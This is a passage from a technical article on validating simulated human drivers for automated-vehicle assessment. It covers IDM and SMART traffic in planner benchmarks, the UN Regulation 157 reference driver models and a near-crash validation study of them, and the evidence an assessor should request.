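The human result is harder to interpret because a replayed driver can't react, so the score drops whenever the surrounding vehicles depart from the recording and get in the way. In nuPlan-R, many of those vehicles are replayed too, which helps the human's score. Still, IDM traffic is a doubtful standard for comparing planners with people, since a real person's driving scores lower in it than a simple planner does.

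Hagedorn and colleagues tested 14 planners in IDM and SMART traffic. Nearly all of them scored lower overall with SMART, although many scored higher in lane changes and turns that required interaction with other vehicles. Rule-based planners scored lower in the harder scenarios, as PDM-Closed did in nuPlan-R, while planners that imitate human drivers scored lower in the simple ones.

In this setup, SMART updates its plan only every half second. It also always chooses the most probable movement, so the same scene always develops the same way. This makes the results repeatable but removes the unusual behaviour that causes many crashes.

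Replaying the traffic can be misleading as well. In *CaRL* (2025), Diffusion Planner scored 90 among replayed vehicles and 83 among IDM vehicles, while PDM-Closed scored above 92 in both. *Driving is a Game* (2025) evaluates its planner in all three kinds of traffic (replayed, IDM and SMART), so readers can at least see such differences.

### The reference drivers in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive on motorways at up to 130 km/h. Some of its requirements are explicit, such as the minimum following distance of 26.7 m at 60 km/h in the 2021 text, as reproduced by Lexploria. Where it gives no explicit requirement, the system must perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver".

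The regulation describes two models of such a driver for three situations: a car cuts in, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower one, or the car ahead brakes. Both models can only brake, not steer. Neither is the IDM or a network trained on recordings.

In performance model 1, the simulated driver begins to perceive a cut-in when the other car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. The driver then needs 0.4 s to recognise the risk and 0.75 s to start braking, and brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 s. The deceleration reaches 7.6 m/s² within 0.6 s.

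Performance model 2 predicts the paths of both cars and rates the danger on a scale from 0 to 1. It brakes at up to 4 m/s² as a precaution and at up to 6 m/s² when a crash is imminent.

*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a large American study of everyday driving. In each, a car had cut in abruptly and the driver behind had braked in time. The researchers removed the driver's braking, kept the car at constant speed and used each model to determine when it would brake. If the driver had not reacted, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

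| Result in 38 near-crashes | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the human | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later than the human | 27 | 10 |
| Didn't brake | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference in timing | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

Model 1's fixed delay accounts for much of its lateness. If the lane is 3.5 m wide, a 1.8 m wide car moving sideways at 1 m/s is about 0.7 m into the lane before model 1 can brake. At 2 m/s, it is 1.8 m in, its full width. In all three crashes, the other car was moving sideways relatively fast, and a person would notice the urgency and react sooner.

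Model 2 has the opposite weakness. It braked more than 2 s before the human in five events, and once for a car that was still two lanes away. An earlier study of ordinary German motorway driving also found that the model often braked for cars that never left their lane.

If a reference driver brakes too late, the assessor may class a crash as unavoidable although a person would have prevented it, so an unsafe system can pass. If the reference driver brakes at the other car's first small movement, it may avoid a crash that no person could have avoided, so a reasonable system can fail. Olleja and colleagues suggest that both models should account for how urgent the situation is, for instance by using the other car's sideways speed.

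None of the human drivers in the test crashed, because the researchers had selected only near-crashes. This probably matters little, since only three of the 685 events they started from were crashes. The small sample is a bigger limitation, because three crashes in the 24 events where a reaction was needed are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 32%. The study also excluded distracted drivers and those who steered away, which suits a test of an attentive driver who can only brake.

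### What an assessor should ask to see

Evidence from ordinary driving isn't enough to validate a driver model, whatever it is used for. The developer should also run the model in recorded near-crashes with the human's reaction removed, as Olleja and colleagues did, and compare when and how hard the model and the human brake. The test should also include real crashes, because they show where people reach their limits. If the model represents surrounding traffic, the recordings should include some distracted or tired drivers.

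The assessor also needs to know which situations the model's data covered. The Naples recordings, for example, contain no lane changes by the follower or the three vehicles ahead, so the models were not fitted to any cut-ins. An automated vehicle can also create situations that the data doesn't cover by driving differently from people. The report should state how much of the test the simulated drivers spent outside the range of their data, and how many collisions happened there.

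Results from at least two quite different driver models are more useful than many runs with one. If the ranking of two systems changes with the driver model used to simulate traffic, as it did in nuPlan-R, the developer should find the scenarios that cause the change and compare the simulated drivers' behaviour there with recordings of human drivers. Averaging each system's scores across the two models would hide the disagreement.

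Finally, the simulated traffic should have crashes and near-crashes about as often as real traffic on similar roads. The ratio of crashes to near-crashes is a useful check because it doesn't depend on the distance driven. In the American data behind the near-crash study, fewer than one in 200 of the selected cut-in and merging events ended in a crash. A driver model that crashes in one in ten comparable events is unrealistic even if its total number of dangerous events is right. The assessor has to define these events in the same way for simulated and real traffic, and allow for minor crashes missing from the statistics.

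Measuring the crash rate directly takes a great deal of simulation. At one rear-end collision per 10 million km, a billion simulated kilometres would produce about 100 collisions, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. Covering that distance would take 2.7 billion runs of 15 s at 25 m/s. The Naples study simulated more runs than that using simple formulas, but a transformer that controls every vehicle needs far more computation per run.

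The alternative is to simulate mainly dangerous situations and weight each one by how often it occurs on real roads. Without the weights, the results can make the risk look higher than it is. In *CCFM*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) deliberately steered learned vehicles into the tested car, causing collisions in up to 83.1% of scenes. This figure shows how well the method creates hard tests. If a planner failed 83% of the time in a situation that arises once in 10 million km, that situation would add about eight collisions per 100 million km.
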